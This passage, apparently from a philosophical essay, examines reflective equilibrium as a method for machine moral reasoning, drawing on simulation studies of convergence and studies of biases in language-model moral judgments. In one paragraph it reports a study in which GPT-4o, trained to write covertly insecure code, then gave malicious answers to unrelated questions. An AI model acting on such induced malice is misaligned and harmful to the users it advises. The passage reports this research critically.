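In 1999, Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula whose values fit together perfectly and whose only aim is to maximise the suffering of others. Sharon Street, who holds that people's reasons depend on their own values, accepted in 2009 that such a Caligula would have reason to torture people. She argued that this is easier to accept once we imagine him in full, because he would be so unlike any real human being.

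Gibbard and Street were writing about what gives people reasons to act, but the example also applies to the method. Suppose a user of Beisbart and colleagues' program enters a pool containing the principle "one must always cause as much suffering as possible" and three verdicts that it implies. If the starting judgments are those three verdicts, the program adopts the principle and keeps all three verdicts. Account, systematicity and faithfulness are all perfect, so the total is 1 under any weights. A kind reasoner whose principle implied the opposite verdicts would get the same score.

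Adding arguments and background theories wouldn't necessarily help. An argument changes someone's mind by appealing to something she already accepts, and Caligula accepts nothing that counts against torture. The far-right person in Knight's example, by contrast, has some faint sympathies that an argument could appeal to. So the method is more likely to correct ordinary prejudice than complete monstrosity, and ordinary prejudice is far more common among people.

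Defenders can also say that Caligula is in equilibrium but still not justified. Scanlon holds that we can accept that someone is well informed and searched conscientiously without having to think that she is justified in her conclusions. This is a sensible reply about Caligula, but it means that a person judging someone else's equilibrium relies on her own moral views. A designer who wants to know whether her program's equilibrium is acceptable would have to do the same.

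Street's point that Caligula is unlike any human is less reassuring about machines, because their starting judgments come from training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they trained GPT-4o to write computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and on a selected set of these, about a fifth of its replies were malicious. Most of its replies were ordinary, so it was not an ideally coherent monster. Making its judgments consistent might have removed the malicious ones, but only by luck, because they happened to be the minority.

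### Whether the method is too conservative

If some of the starting judgments are bad, the result depends heavily on how readily a reasoner using the method gives them up. Singer's 1974 complaint and Kelly and McGrath's case both suggest that she would keep too many of them. On this view, she can make her opinions consistent with slight changes, so coherence gives her little incentive to revise them substantially.

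In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tested this by comparing Beisbart and colleagues' program with two deliberately conservative procedures. The first, which he calls streamlining, finds the smallest set of the reasoner's own judgments that implies the rest, then adjusts her judgments to match exactly what that set implies. The second, simplistic adaptation, leaves her judgments alone if they are consistent and drops one at random if they are not.

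In the trolley cases, none of the reasoner's three starting judgments implies another, so streamlining keeps all three as principles. It adds only their one consequence, the rejection of the rule that one must let five die if saving them requires killing one. Simplistic adaptation changes nothing, because the three judgments are consistent. Beisbart and colleagues' program, with the weights that favor simplicity, adopts that rule and reverses the judgment about the bystander.

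Freivogel ran the comparison on 11,250 combinations of 225 argument networks, 25 sets of starting judgments and two settings of the weights. He used three measures:

| Measure | What it tracks | Conservative procedure | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far the views move from the start | Streamlining | Worse in one set of runs, better in the other |
| Inconsistency preservation | Whether a contradictory start leads to a contradictory end | Simplistic adaptation | Worse in one set of runs, better in the other |
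| Axiomatic simplicity | How simple the resulting principles are | Streamlining | Similar in one set of runs, better in the other |

He concluded that the program does significantly better than the conservative procedures for some weights, mostly those that strongly favor account and systematicity. So whether the method is too conservative depends on the weights. Baumberger and Brun describe an equilibrium as a position that is stable between a "conservative" pull from the starting judgments and a "progressive" pull from the reasoner's goals, such as having a simple theory. In the program, the weights set how strong each pull is.

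Freivogel's dissertation shows what can go wrong when faithfulness to the starting judgments gets too much weight. He proves that if someone swaps the weights on account and faithfulness, any global optimum in which the theory conflicts with the starting judgments has a counterpart with the same total. The reasoner has corrected her judgments to fit the theory in one of these states and kept them in the other. In the trolley run with weights that favor simplicity, the reasoner gave up the judgment that the bystander may divert the trolley, and the total was 0.994. Swapping the weights on account (0.55) and faithfulness (0.10) gives the same total, but the reasoner now contradicts herself by accepting both that the bystander may divert the trolley and the rule that forbids it.

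This also happens outside trolley cases. Across 276,000 simulated setups, Freivogel counted how many of the runs that ended in a global optimum also reached full equilibrium, where judgments and theory match exactly. The average share was 74% when account outweighed faithfulness and 13% when it didn't. A designer who gives faithfulness the largest weight so that her program respects people's starting judgments will usually get a result that isn't a full equilibrium.

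A program that gives little weight to staying faithful to its starting judgments will drop whichever ones fit worst with the others, and those may be the best ones. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes that helping the enslaved man Jim escape is theft, which fits everything else he has learned about right and wrong. His sympathy for Jim doesn't fit, so a program that gave weight mostly to simplicity and fit would conclude that he should turn Jim in.

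The sentences in Freivogel's simulations have no content, so the simulations can show that a contradiction has disappeared but not that a prejudice has. He acknowledges that randomly generated examples can't settle whether the improvement in someone's views is enough to justify them. Millgram, who is more doubtful, argues that whether or not the method is overly conservative, nobody can count on pressure toward equilibrium to drive change across philosophy.

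### Order and framing

So far the starting judgments have been a fixed list, but a person's judgments can depend on how someone asks for them. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found this in professional philosophers, whom they compared with academics from other fields.

Researchers varied the order of trolley cases and the wording of a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. In that problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One program will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Many people prefer the certain option when it is described as saving 200, but prefer the gamble when the certain option is described as letting 400 die, though the numbers are the same.

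The philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics to the order and wording of the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce either effect. Philosophers who were familiar with the problems, reported already having a stable opinion, or claimed expertise on the very issue were no less susceptible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study, from 2012, found that the order of the cases also changed which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards.

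This is a problem for reflective equilibrium because the same irrelevant factor can shift the judgments and the principles together, so that they agree. People tend to judge the bystander's diversion more harshly when they have just considered pushing the man. Suppose a reasoner considers the push first and therefore judges that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Her three judgments now perfectly fit the rule against killing one to save five, and Beisbart and colleagues' program gives that result a total of 1 under any weights. If she considers the bystander first, she starts from the usual three judgments, and the verdict depends on the weights. A designer who saw only the perfect score would think that considering the push first had led to the better-justified view.

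The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply on behalf of the wide form: the reasoner can learn about these effects from psychology and compensate for them. She can discount a judgment that depends on the order. But she can learn from psychology only that her answer varies, not which order leads to the right one.

Language models have similar weaknesses and some of their own. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with people. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. Most of the models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it.

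For example, a model with this habit might answer "no" when asked whether the bystander may divert the trolley, and "no" again when asked whether he must leave it alone. Recording both answers as starting judgments would create a contradiction that came only from the phrasing. In *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements* (2025), Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg found that an even smaller change, relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", could alter the models' choices. They concluded that some earlier findings about what models prefer did not hold up.

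Models released since then may be steadier. A designer can also take precautions that don't work with people. She can put each case to a model in a separate conversation, so that no earlier case influences the answer, and she can ask about the same case in fifty wordings. If the model permits the diversion in 48 of them, the judgment is probably worth recording. If it does so in 27, she has learned mainly that the model has no settled view, and she should record that instead. She still has to choose the wordings and the cut-off. And a verdict that stays the same across every wording could be as bad as that of the random killer, who would give the same answer however anyone asked.

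### Whose judgments to start from

Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium usually start from their own judgments. Someone building a machine reasoner has at least three sources to choose from: the machine's own judgments, those of the person it serves, or those of a whole population.

The machine's own judgments are the easiest to collect, but they largely result from its developer's decisions. Cheung and colleagues' results suggest that the biases they found came from the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A developer who starts from the model's judgments is therefore partly starting from her own company's training choices, which she has not examined as moral claims.

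A machine that advises one person could start from that person's judgments instead. This suits the method best, because Rawls and Daniels intended it for individuals working out their own views, and the person can object when a revision seems wrong to her. However, the machine would also help the random killer become more systematic. A company might reasonably refuse to offer that help, but its refusal would impose the kind of outside restriction that Scanlon's version of the method rules out.

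There is a case for starting from many people's judgments when a decision affects many people. In 2021, Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed a method they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Their example was the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They argued that policymakers should neither turn these preferences straight into policy nor ignore them. Instead, they proposed using survey data in a deliberation aimed at coherence among public attitudes, behaviour and competing ethical principles. Public attitudes carry more weight where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus.

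That proposal lets policymakers discard a preference such as sparing people of higher social status, which the Moral Machine also found. But someone has to decide which matters are open to reasonable disagreement, and that is a moral judgment. It seems better to say whose judgment it is than to present the result as purely public opinion.

Other philosophers collect judgments by talking to people. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in light of what they heard. De Shalit has also recommended strolling through different parts of a city and asking people to join a discussion. Alice Baderin doubts that the public can also supply theories, since many people may have no political principles, and those who do may have conflicting ones. She would use the public's judgments about particular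 cases and leave the theorising to the philosopher. The philosopher may reject some of these judgments but should worry if this keeps happening.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a powerful AI should start from wishes people don't yet have. It would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and only where these extrapolated wishes agree. One of his reasons was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the system's initial design.

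The proposal resembles Rawls's considered judgments, except that it idealises the person as well as the conditions in which she judges. It would correct many errors that come from ignorance or haste, but it would do less about bad values. Caligula, for example, would be a more effective torturer if he knew more and became more the person he wished to be. The proposal also has the machine, rather than people, make the corrections. A person using reflective equilibrium can reject a proposed principle, but an extrapolated person exists only as the machine's prediction, so nobody can ask her whether the prediction is correct.

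### One body of text

A language model's knowledge comes from different sources than a population's judgments do. This matters for Daniels's independence constraint, which requires background theories to rest partly on different judgments from those that support the principles. A model learns both its moral verdicts and its background theories from the same text, so agreement between them may add no support, as with the witnesses in the table's last column, who all copied the same witness.

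A model can learn two claims from the same text without either depending on the other. For example, it learns from books both that DNA tests can identify people and that it is wrong to convict the innocent. The books only report the laboratory work behind the claim about DNA, and that work would have come out the same whatever anyone thought about justice. When a background theory rests on evidence of this kind, a model that learned it from text can satisfy the constraint about as well as a person who read it in a book.

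The trouble is greater with theories that rest on argument, such as those about free will or what a person is. Some of the writers a model learned from may have accepted hard determinism only out of sympathy for the badly off, like the reasoner in the poverty example. The model could then be confident in hard determinism partly because of their sympathy, with no record of the connection. Its later agreement that no one should be badly off would look like independent support.

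Further training can create the same dependence more directly. If a developer trains a model to respect people's choices, the model's verdicts will probably favor autonomy, and it may also be more likely to accept theories of the person that stress autonomy. The verdicts and theories would then agree because of one decision by the developer.

People have this problem too, because the same upbringing shapes both their moral reactions and their general outlook. But a person also has experiences that don't come from her teachers, such as seeing someone in pain, and these sometimes lead her to question what she was taught.

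A designer could test in several ways whether the theories a model accepts depend on its training. Asking the model why it accepts a theory is the easiest test but the least reliable. Comparing the model before and after the company's further training would show whether that training changed its verdicts and theories together. The most direct test would be to train a second model without the moral texts and see whether it still found the theory plausible. That would be expensive, and the moral texts would be hard to separate out because much philosophical writing is both moral and theoretical.

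It would probably be more practical for a designer to take the judgments about cases from people and have the model propose principles and background theories. Baderin uses the public's judgments mainly because they are independent of the philosopher's principles, which a philosopher's own judgments rarely are. Here the judgments would not be fully independent of the model's principles, because the model was trained on a great deal of what such people write. Baderin's critics can also point out that nobody is left to do the mutual adjustment, since the people who hold the judgments don't see the principles. The designer would have to go back to the same people, show them the principle that conflicts with their verdict on the bystander, and ask which of the two they would give up.

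## Whether separate systems would reach different equilibria

If a designer shows people the principle that conflicts with their verdict on the bystander, some will give up the verdict and others will give up the principle. Each group can then adjust its other views to fit, and the two groups will reach different equilibria. Simulations give some idea of how often reasoners who follow the method carefully diverge in this way. Philosophers disagree about whether this divergence undermines the reasoners' claim to be justified.

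### Two kinds of convergence

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath distinguished two kinds of convergence in 2010. Intrapersonal convergence means that one reasoner with one starting point can reach only one equilibrium. Interpersonal convergence means that different reasoners with different starting points reach the same equilibrium. Interpersonal convergence requires intrapersonal convergence, because if a single starting point can lead to two equilibria, two people who share it can reach different ones. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asked whether reflective equilibrium is unique but declined to speculate.

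Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, use "intrapersonal convergence" loosely, to mean only that a reasoner reaches some equilibrium. In this sense, a person can converge on every attempt and still reach a different equilibrium each time.

### Five causes of divergence

| Cause | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting judgments | One reasoner thinks the bystander may divert the trolley, and another thinks he may not | Agreeing on the judgments first |
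| Different weights | One cares more about a simple theory, and another about keeping her judgments | Agreeing on the numbers |
| Ties | Two theories score the same, and each reasoner flips a coin | A shared rule for breaking ties |
| Different responses to a conflict | One amends her principle, and another sets the awkward case aside | A shared policy for conflicts |
| Different orders | One tests her principle on the judge first, and another on the bystander | A shared order |

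Two people who agree about everything at the start can still reach different equilibria if they break ties differently, respond differently to a conflict, or work in a different order. Bonevac's objection about order and McPherson's about underdetermined adjustments both concern this kind of divergence.

Two reasoners who start with different judgments may still reach the same equilibrium, depending on the weights they share. Suppose one starts with the usual three trolley judgments, and the other differs only in thinking that the bystander must not divert the trolley. In Beisbart and colleagues' program, with weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, both adopt the rule that one must let five die if saving them requires killing one. With weights of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, each keeps her own judgment about the bystander, and they never agree.

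### A tie between two equilibria

A worked example from Beisbart and colleagues shows how a single reasoner can have two equilibria. In their pool of seven sentences, a implies c, d, e and not-f, while b implies e, f, g and not-d. The reasoner starts by accepting c, d, e, f and g, which are consistent, and none of which implies another.

A theory with a as its only principle accounts for c, d and e but contradicts f. A theory with b as its only principle accounts for e, f and g but contradicts d. No theory can contain both, because a and b are inconsistent. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, a run can go like this:

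| Step | Theory | Judgments | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a theory | b, c | c, d, e, f, g | 0.970 |
| 2. Revise the judgments | b, c | not-a, b, c, not-d, e, f, g | 0.987 |
| 3. Choose a theory | b | not-a, b, c, not-d, e, f, g | 0.991 |
| 4. Revise the judgments | b | not-a, b, not-d, e, f, g | 0.992 |

The program adds c as a second principle in step 1 and removes it in step 3 because the account measure is curved, so each further misfit lowers the score more when the fit is already poor. At the start, the theory contradicts d and the reasoner has no view on a or b, so covering c justifies a second principle. By step 3 everything else fits, and a simpler theory counts for more than covering one extra judgment.

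In step 1, the theory made of a and g also scores exactly 0.970, and the program picks one of the two theories at random. If it picks a and g, the run mirrors the same steps and ends with a as the theory, the judgments a, not-b, c, d, e and not-f, and the same total of 0.992. Both end states are full equilibrium states, and no other state scores higher.

The two equilibria contradict each other on a, b, d and f, and share only e. A designer who looked at a single run would see judgments that match the theory perfectly, and would not see that an equally good equilibrium contradicts most of them. Beisbart and colleagues ask whether a program should follow both branches when it meets a tie. A machine that gives moral advice probably should, at least when the branches lead to different advice.

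A person would seldom be this evenly balanced. If she were slightly surer of d than of f, she would have a reason to choose a, but the program could not take that reason into account.

### How often simulated reasoners agree

Freivogel measured how common such cases are. He generated 13,000 random networks of arguments over seven sentences and their negations, and gave each network two random sets of starting judgments, for a total of 26,000 setups. All used weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Whenever a run reached a tie, the computer followed every branch.

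He counted only runs that ended in full equilibrium states, reasoning that critics can't hold a bad result against the method if the result falls short of the method's own ideal. About half the setups (13,621) reached at least one such state, and 77% of those reached exactly one. In 2,444 networks, each of the two starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium state, and the two states matched in 27% of these networks.

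A single simulated reasoner therefore usually has one ideal result, but two reasoners usually have different ones. Freivogel calls the 27% respectable because he chose the networks and starting judgments at random. That seems fair, since people who argue about trolley problems usually agree on much more than two random lists of judgments do. The 77% is less impressive than it looks because it excludes setups that never reached a full equilibrium state. Of all 26,000 setups, only 40% led to exactly one such state.

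Complete agreement is a demanding test, so he also used two milder ones. Two positions are compatible if someone could accept both without contradicting herself. Similarity compares them sentence by sentence, counting 2 for each contradiction and 1 for each sentence on which only one position takes a view. The score is 1 minus the total divided by twice the number of sentences. The two equilibria in the tied example contradict each other on four sentences, and only one of them takes a view on another two, so their similarity is 1 − 10/14, or about 0.29.

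The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before the runs to 31% afterwards, and average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57. Of the initially compatible pairs, 17% became incompatible. This can happen when the only theories that would suit both reasoners are too complicated and each settles for a simpler one.

Some of the increase in compatibility has little to do with agreement. A pair counts as incompatible if either reasoner's starting judgments contain a hidden contradiction, so removing the contradiction may make the pair compatible even though neither reasoner has moved toward the other. The rise in similarity is better evidence of agreement, but it is modest.

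The results also depend on the weights:

| Account, systematicity, faithfulness | One start, one equilibrium | Two starts, same equilibrium | Compatible pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18%, 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7%, 31% |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5%, 31% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13%, 30% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13%, 23% |

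Changing the weights barely affects how often one starting point leads to a single equilibrium, but it greatly affects how often two reasoners agree. They agree most when systematicity has the largest weight. Freivogel attributes this to the demand for simple, far-reaching theories, which rules out most candidates and so leaves two reasoners fewer ways to differ. A designer could therefore get more agreement by raising that weight, but the reasoners would agree because she had given them the same preference for simple theories, so their agreement would not be evidence that they had discovered anything about the subject.

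### Whether anything goes

Critics sometimes make the more extreme charge that the method could justify any view. Freivogel distinguished two versions of this charge and tested it on 30 networks, using all 2,186 possible sets of starting judgments for each, or 65,580 setups.

No network had about as many equilibria as starting points, contrary to one view. In the median network, the 870 starting points that led to a full equilibrium state reached only 22 different ones.

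The other version, about single sentences, is that if a claim belongs to some equilibrium, its negation belongs to another. This was true in all 30 networks, where every sentence belonged to an equilibrium that could be reached from some starting point. But only 8 of the 30,879 individual starting points led to equilibria that together covered every sentence and its negation.

Freivogel does not think the sentence-level result is a problem. His simulated reasoners never meet, so they never learn that others have reached very different equilibria, which would give them a reason to reconsider their own. He also used every possible starting point, including ones as strange as the random killer's. Still, the result gives the critics some support. Someone who wants to defend a particular verdict can always find starting judgments that lead to it, so the method can't settle a dispute between people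 who are free to start anywhere.

He doubts that larger problems would produce more agreement. Rechnitzer's study of precaution involved more than a hundred elements. A hundred sentences allow more than 10⁴⁷ possible sets of judgments and many more chances for ties.

### Ten reasoners who take cases one at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a different model, in which a reasoner meets cases one by one, as philosophers do when someone devises a new thought experiment. Each case is a string of five yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. Some cases come with an intuition that the reasoner should accept or reject them.

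If a case has no intuition, the reasoner classifies it by her principle. If it has one that conflicts with her principle, she has four possible responses:

- ignore the intuition and follow the principle;
- postpone the case and come back to it later, by which time it has lost its intuition;
- change the principle by choosing a new central case;
- change the tolerance, which loosens or tightens the principle.

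A simplified trolley example shows how quickly these choices matter. It describes each case by three yes-or-no features: whether the act saves more people than it kills, whether the death is a side effect, and whether the person acts from a distance. The bystander's case is YYY, a judge framing an innocent person is YNY, and pushing the man off the bridge is YNN. Suppose a reasoner holds the principle that an act is permissible if it differs from YYY in at most one feature. She accepts the bystander's case, then considers the judge's case, which her principle permits but her intuition rejects.

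She decides to change the central case as little as possible without reversing her verdict on the bystander. Two options are equally good. With NYY as the central case, the principle forbids both framing and the push. With YYN, it forbids framing but permits the push. Unless she also has an intuition about the push, her verdict on it will depend on which option she happened to choose.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter's full model has 128 possible equilibria, apart from trivial ones that accept or reject every case. Several of their modelling choices favour agreement within each reasoner. A reasoner never reopens a case she has classified and considers each case at most twice, so she is certain to reach an equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten reasoners. In some communities the reasoners mostly changed the central case, in some they mostly changed the tolerance, and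 in some they picked a response at random.

Without shared supports, ten reasoners reached close to ten equilibria on average. Baumgaertner and Lassiter then added supports that all ten reasoners shared. These could be a starting principle, habits for handling conflicts, a ranking of features by importance, an order of cases, the number of intuitions, or the intuitions themselves. The intuitions could also follow a pattern, so that reasoners had an intuition to accept a case only if it had a certain feature.

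A shared starting principle helped communities converge the most. Even the best result among communities with different starting principles was worse than the worst result among communities that shared one. When reasoners also shared habits, a ranking of features, the number of intuitions and the order of cases, they reached few equilibria as long as they consistently used one main response. Even these conditions did not guarantee a single equilibrium, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter say it would be extremely surprising if real people met them. Reasoners who responded at random did worst. Patterned intuitions helped only when there were few intuitions.

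Having more intuitions made the reasoners diverge more, although philosophers collect intuitions about cases partly in the hope that the cases will decide between principles. In this model, each added intuition can create another conflict, and each conflict requires a choice. The reasoners never reopen earlier verdicts, so the effects of these choices accumulate. Reasoners who adjusted only their tolerance diverged less, because they had fewer options, but some of them tightened their principle until it accepted no cases.

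### Why the two studies have different emphases

Freivogel concludes that the method promotes agreement to some extent, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter find shared equilibrium surprisingly hard to reach. The results are compatible, and much of the difference comes from what each study counts and what it holds fixed.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter count how many equilibria remain among ten reasoners, so two that differ slightly count as two. They also checked for near misses and found that the final principles usually did not overlap much. Freivogel's identity test gave a similar result, with 73% of his pairs failing. He bases his more hopeful conclusion on compatibility and similarity.

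The two simulated reasoners in each of his pairs also share the same sentences, arguments, three weights and program, and differ only in their starting judgments. In the other study's terms, these shared features are strong supports. One of them is a preference for simple theories, which draws his reasoners together. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, everyone has a single principle of the same form, so simplicity never favours one principle over another.

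The models also differ in whether a reasoner can revise earlier judgments. Freivogel's program has every sentence available at each step and can reverse any judgment. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, the next case is always new and earlier verdicts are final, so chance events early in a run have lasting effects. Real reasoners are somewhere between the two, since they meet cases one at a time but reopen old ones.

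Neither study lets reasoners talk to one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that talking would do much to help them agree. They mention courts, where a judge must rule as consistently as possible with earlier decisions, so each decision narrows the next judge's choices. A similar rule would produce more agreement among reasoners, but it would also spread a bad early decision.

### Agreement on justice without agreement on morality

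Rawls did not expect everyone in a free society to hold the same moral outlook. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens with different religious and philosophical doctrines could still accept the same political conception of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. He called this an overlapping consensus. So two people whose equilibria differ on most questions could still agree on the ones a shared government has to settle.

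He showed that such a consensus is possible but not that it is likely. *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (Lohse 2024) uses a version of Beisbart and colleagues' program to study when it would arise. This version changes one sentence at a time. The pool has 17 sentences and their negations: four general doctrines, twelve particular moral verdicts and one political conception of justice. Whether each doctrine implies, contradicts or has no bearing on each verdict is set at random. Citizens start with random judgments about the verdicts only.

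Lohse varied how the doctrines were related to the political conception and ran 70,000 simulations. Citizens accepted the conception in about 35% of them. These are the average rates for the three relations that seem possible between a real doctrine and a political conception:

| Relation of a doctrine to the conception | Acceptance when no doctrine has it | Acceptance when all four have it |
|---|---|---|
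| Supports it | 33.5% | 74.5% |
| Contradicts it | about 40% | 0% |
| Neutral | 39.4% | 0% |

Only support raised acceptance, which fits Rawls's assumption that every doctrine has to support the conception. Lohse finds this worrying because the condition is demanding, since many people's doctrines don't cover constitutions.

The zero for neutral doctrines follows almost directly from the model's design, though. Citizens start with no political judgments, so only a doctrine could lead them to the conception. A person already convinced that religious persecution is wrong has a reason to accept a liberal constitution even if her theology is neutral about it. Lohse acknowledges this and suggests adding political judgments to the model, which might overturn the result.

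Even the 74.5% is only the share of single runs in which a citizen accepted the conception, not the share of societies that would reach a consensus. If ten citizens each had that chance independently, all ten would accept it about one time in twenty. The true share of societies reaching a consensus is probably higher, because citizens who consider the same doctrines are not independent and Rawls needs most of them to accept the conception rather than all. Lohse also warns that a high rate could occur because everyone settled on the same doctrine, which would be ordinary agreement and would not solve Rawls's problem.

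### The argument that the method is too weak

Kelly and McGrath think that a good method should lead people who follow it perfectly toward the same views over time. On this basis critics argue that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify anything. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. Two people can follow the method without a mistake and reach equilibria that contradict each other.
2. Anyone who reaches an equilibrium this way is justified in the views it contains.
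3. So two people can be justified in contradictory views.
4. If a method can justify contradictory views, it gives nobody a reason to prefer her own view to its rival.
5. A method that gives no such reason is too weak to justify moral views.

The simulations support the first premise for simple versions of the method. Defenders of the wide form hope background theories and further arguments would reduce disagreement, and Daniels thought they would at least make it more tractable. But DePaul, who defends a wide and radical version, expects people to end with a small number of significantly different moral views.

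Scanlon rejects the second premise because he thinks a conscientious search doesn't guarantee justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that people who disagree should look for where their reasoning diverged, whether in the judgments they began with, in a later adjustment, or in the principles they considered. At each point of divergence, each person should ask whether she made the better decision or should now revise it.

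This is good advice for many disagreements. If one person let the five workmen die only because she had never heard of the principle about killing as a means, she can consider it now, and her equilibrium may change. But in the tied example there is nothing for the procedure to correct, because the two paths differ only in a random choice, and neither reasoner made it better than the other.

Pluralists accept that contradictory views can be equally justified in such cases, but deny that this makes the method too weak. Elgin and Rechnitzer both take a pluralist position, and Freivogel thinks his results favour one. Two doctors can read the same ambiguous scan, reason well and reach different diagnoses. Each is justified, and neither has to conclude that medicine can't justify anything. On this view, the method can still rule out most positions even when it leaves several.

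Critics answer that accepting different equilibria as equally well justified is relativism, the view that what is justified for one person is not justified for another and that no standard applies to both. Scanlon disagrees, because judging two equilibria equally well justified means comparing them by one standard, and that judgment is as objective as judging one better than the other. A relativist would say that no such comparison is possible.

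Scanlon's answer seems right about relativism, but the pluralist reply leaves a practical problem. The doctors can order another test, but the bystander has to pull the switch or leave it alone, and telling him that both choices are equally justified doesn't help him decide. Richard Brandt and others complained that the method offers no way to resolve disagreements. Someone who learns that the opposite view is as well supported as her own also has some reason to hold hers less firmly.

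How much the argument matters depends on what a defender of the method claims. Some, such as David Brink, combine the method with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and treat equilibrium as evidence of those facts. Divergence is a serious difficulty for them, since at most one of two contradictory views is true. It is less serious for Rawls, who wrote in 1974 that the method "does not presuppose the existence of objective moral truths". Carl Knight has argued that even realists can tolerate divergence, because a person's belief can become better justified without any change in the facts.

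### Copies of one program

If a designer runs the same program on a thousand computers with the same starting judgments, weights and rule for ties, she will get the same equilibrium a thousand times. Interpersonal convergence is therefore easy for machines, but convergence of this kind adds no evidence that the equilibrium is right, because the thousand results are not independent.

Copies can agree because they share a rule for breaking ties, even when the starting judgments don't settle the question. Suppose that in the tied example every copy takes the theory that comes first alphabetically. All of them will choose a and g and reject f. If each copy flips a coin instead, about half will accept f, and the designer can see from the disagreement that the starting judgments don't settle f. She could also learn this by deliberately running copies with different weights and orders.

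Disagreement between programs is also easier to explain than disagreement between people. When two people disagree, they have to reconstruct what each of them thought and when. A designer can give two programs the same starting judgments, then the same weights, then the same order of cases, rerunning both after each change until their verdicts agree. The last change identifies the cause of the disagreement, or one of its causes, because sometimes two differences matter only in combination.

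### Agreement among language models

Language models from different companies differ, but their judgments are not independent, because the models learn from much of the same text and companies use similar methods to train them afterwards. If several models advise the bystander to do nothing, for example, they may agree only because they share the bias toward inaction that Cheung and colleagues found.

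Broader evidence comes from questions with known answers. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options and the models choose among them independently and at random, they would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, which makes it harder to catch one good model's mistakes by checking it with another. Nobody can run the same test on moral questions, which have no answer key, but there is no obvious reason to expect more independence there.

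Debate does not clearly help separate systems converge. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assigned blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts described on Reddit, and could revise their verdicts after seeing one another's. When they all answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most about 3% of cases, while the other two changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When they answered in turn, the order affected the verdicts, especially those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini. All three models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

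A debate like this can end in agreement because one model gives way more easily when they disagree, which is little evidence that the other was right. The agreement of the model that gave way then adds no independent support for the verdict. A researcher can't tell from the final verdicts alone whether this happened, so she needs to record each model's verdict before the debate begins.

A designer can also try a rough exchange of the models' starting judgments. Language models don't store these separately from their weights on the three aims, but she can ask one model to write down its judgments about a set of cases and have the other work from that list. If the two then agree about the bystander, their disagreement probably came from the judgments. If they still disagree, they are probably resolving the conflict between principle and judgment differently, and collecting more judgments from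 either of them won't make them agree.
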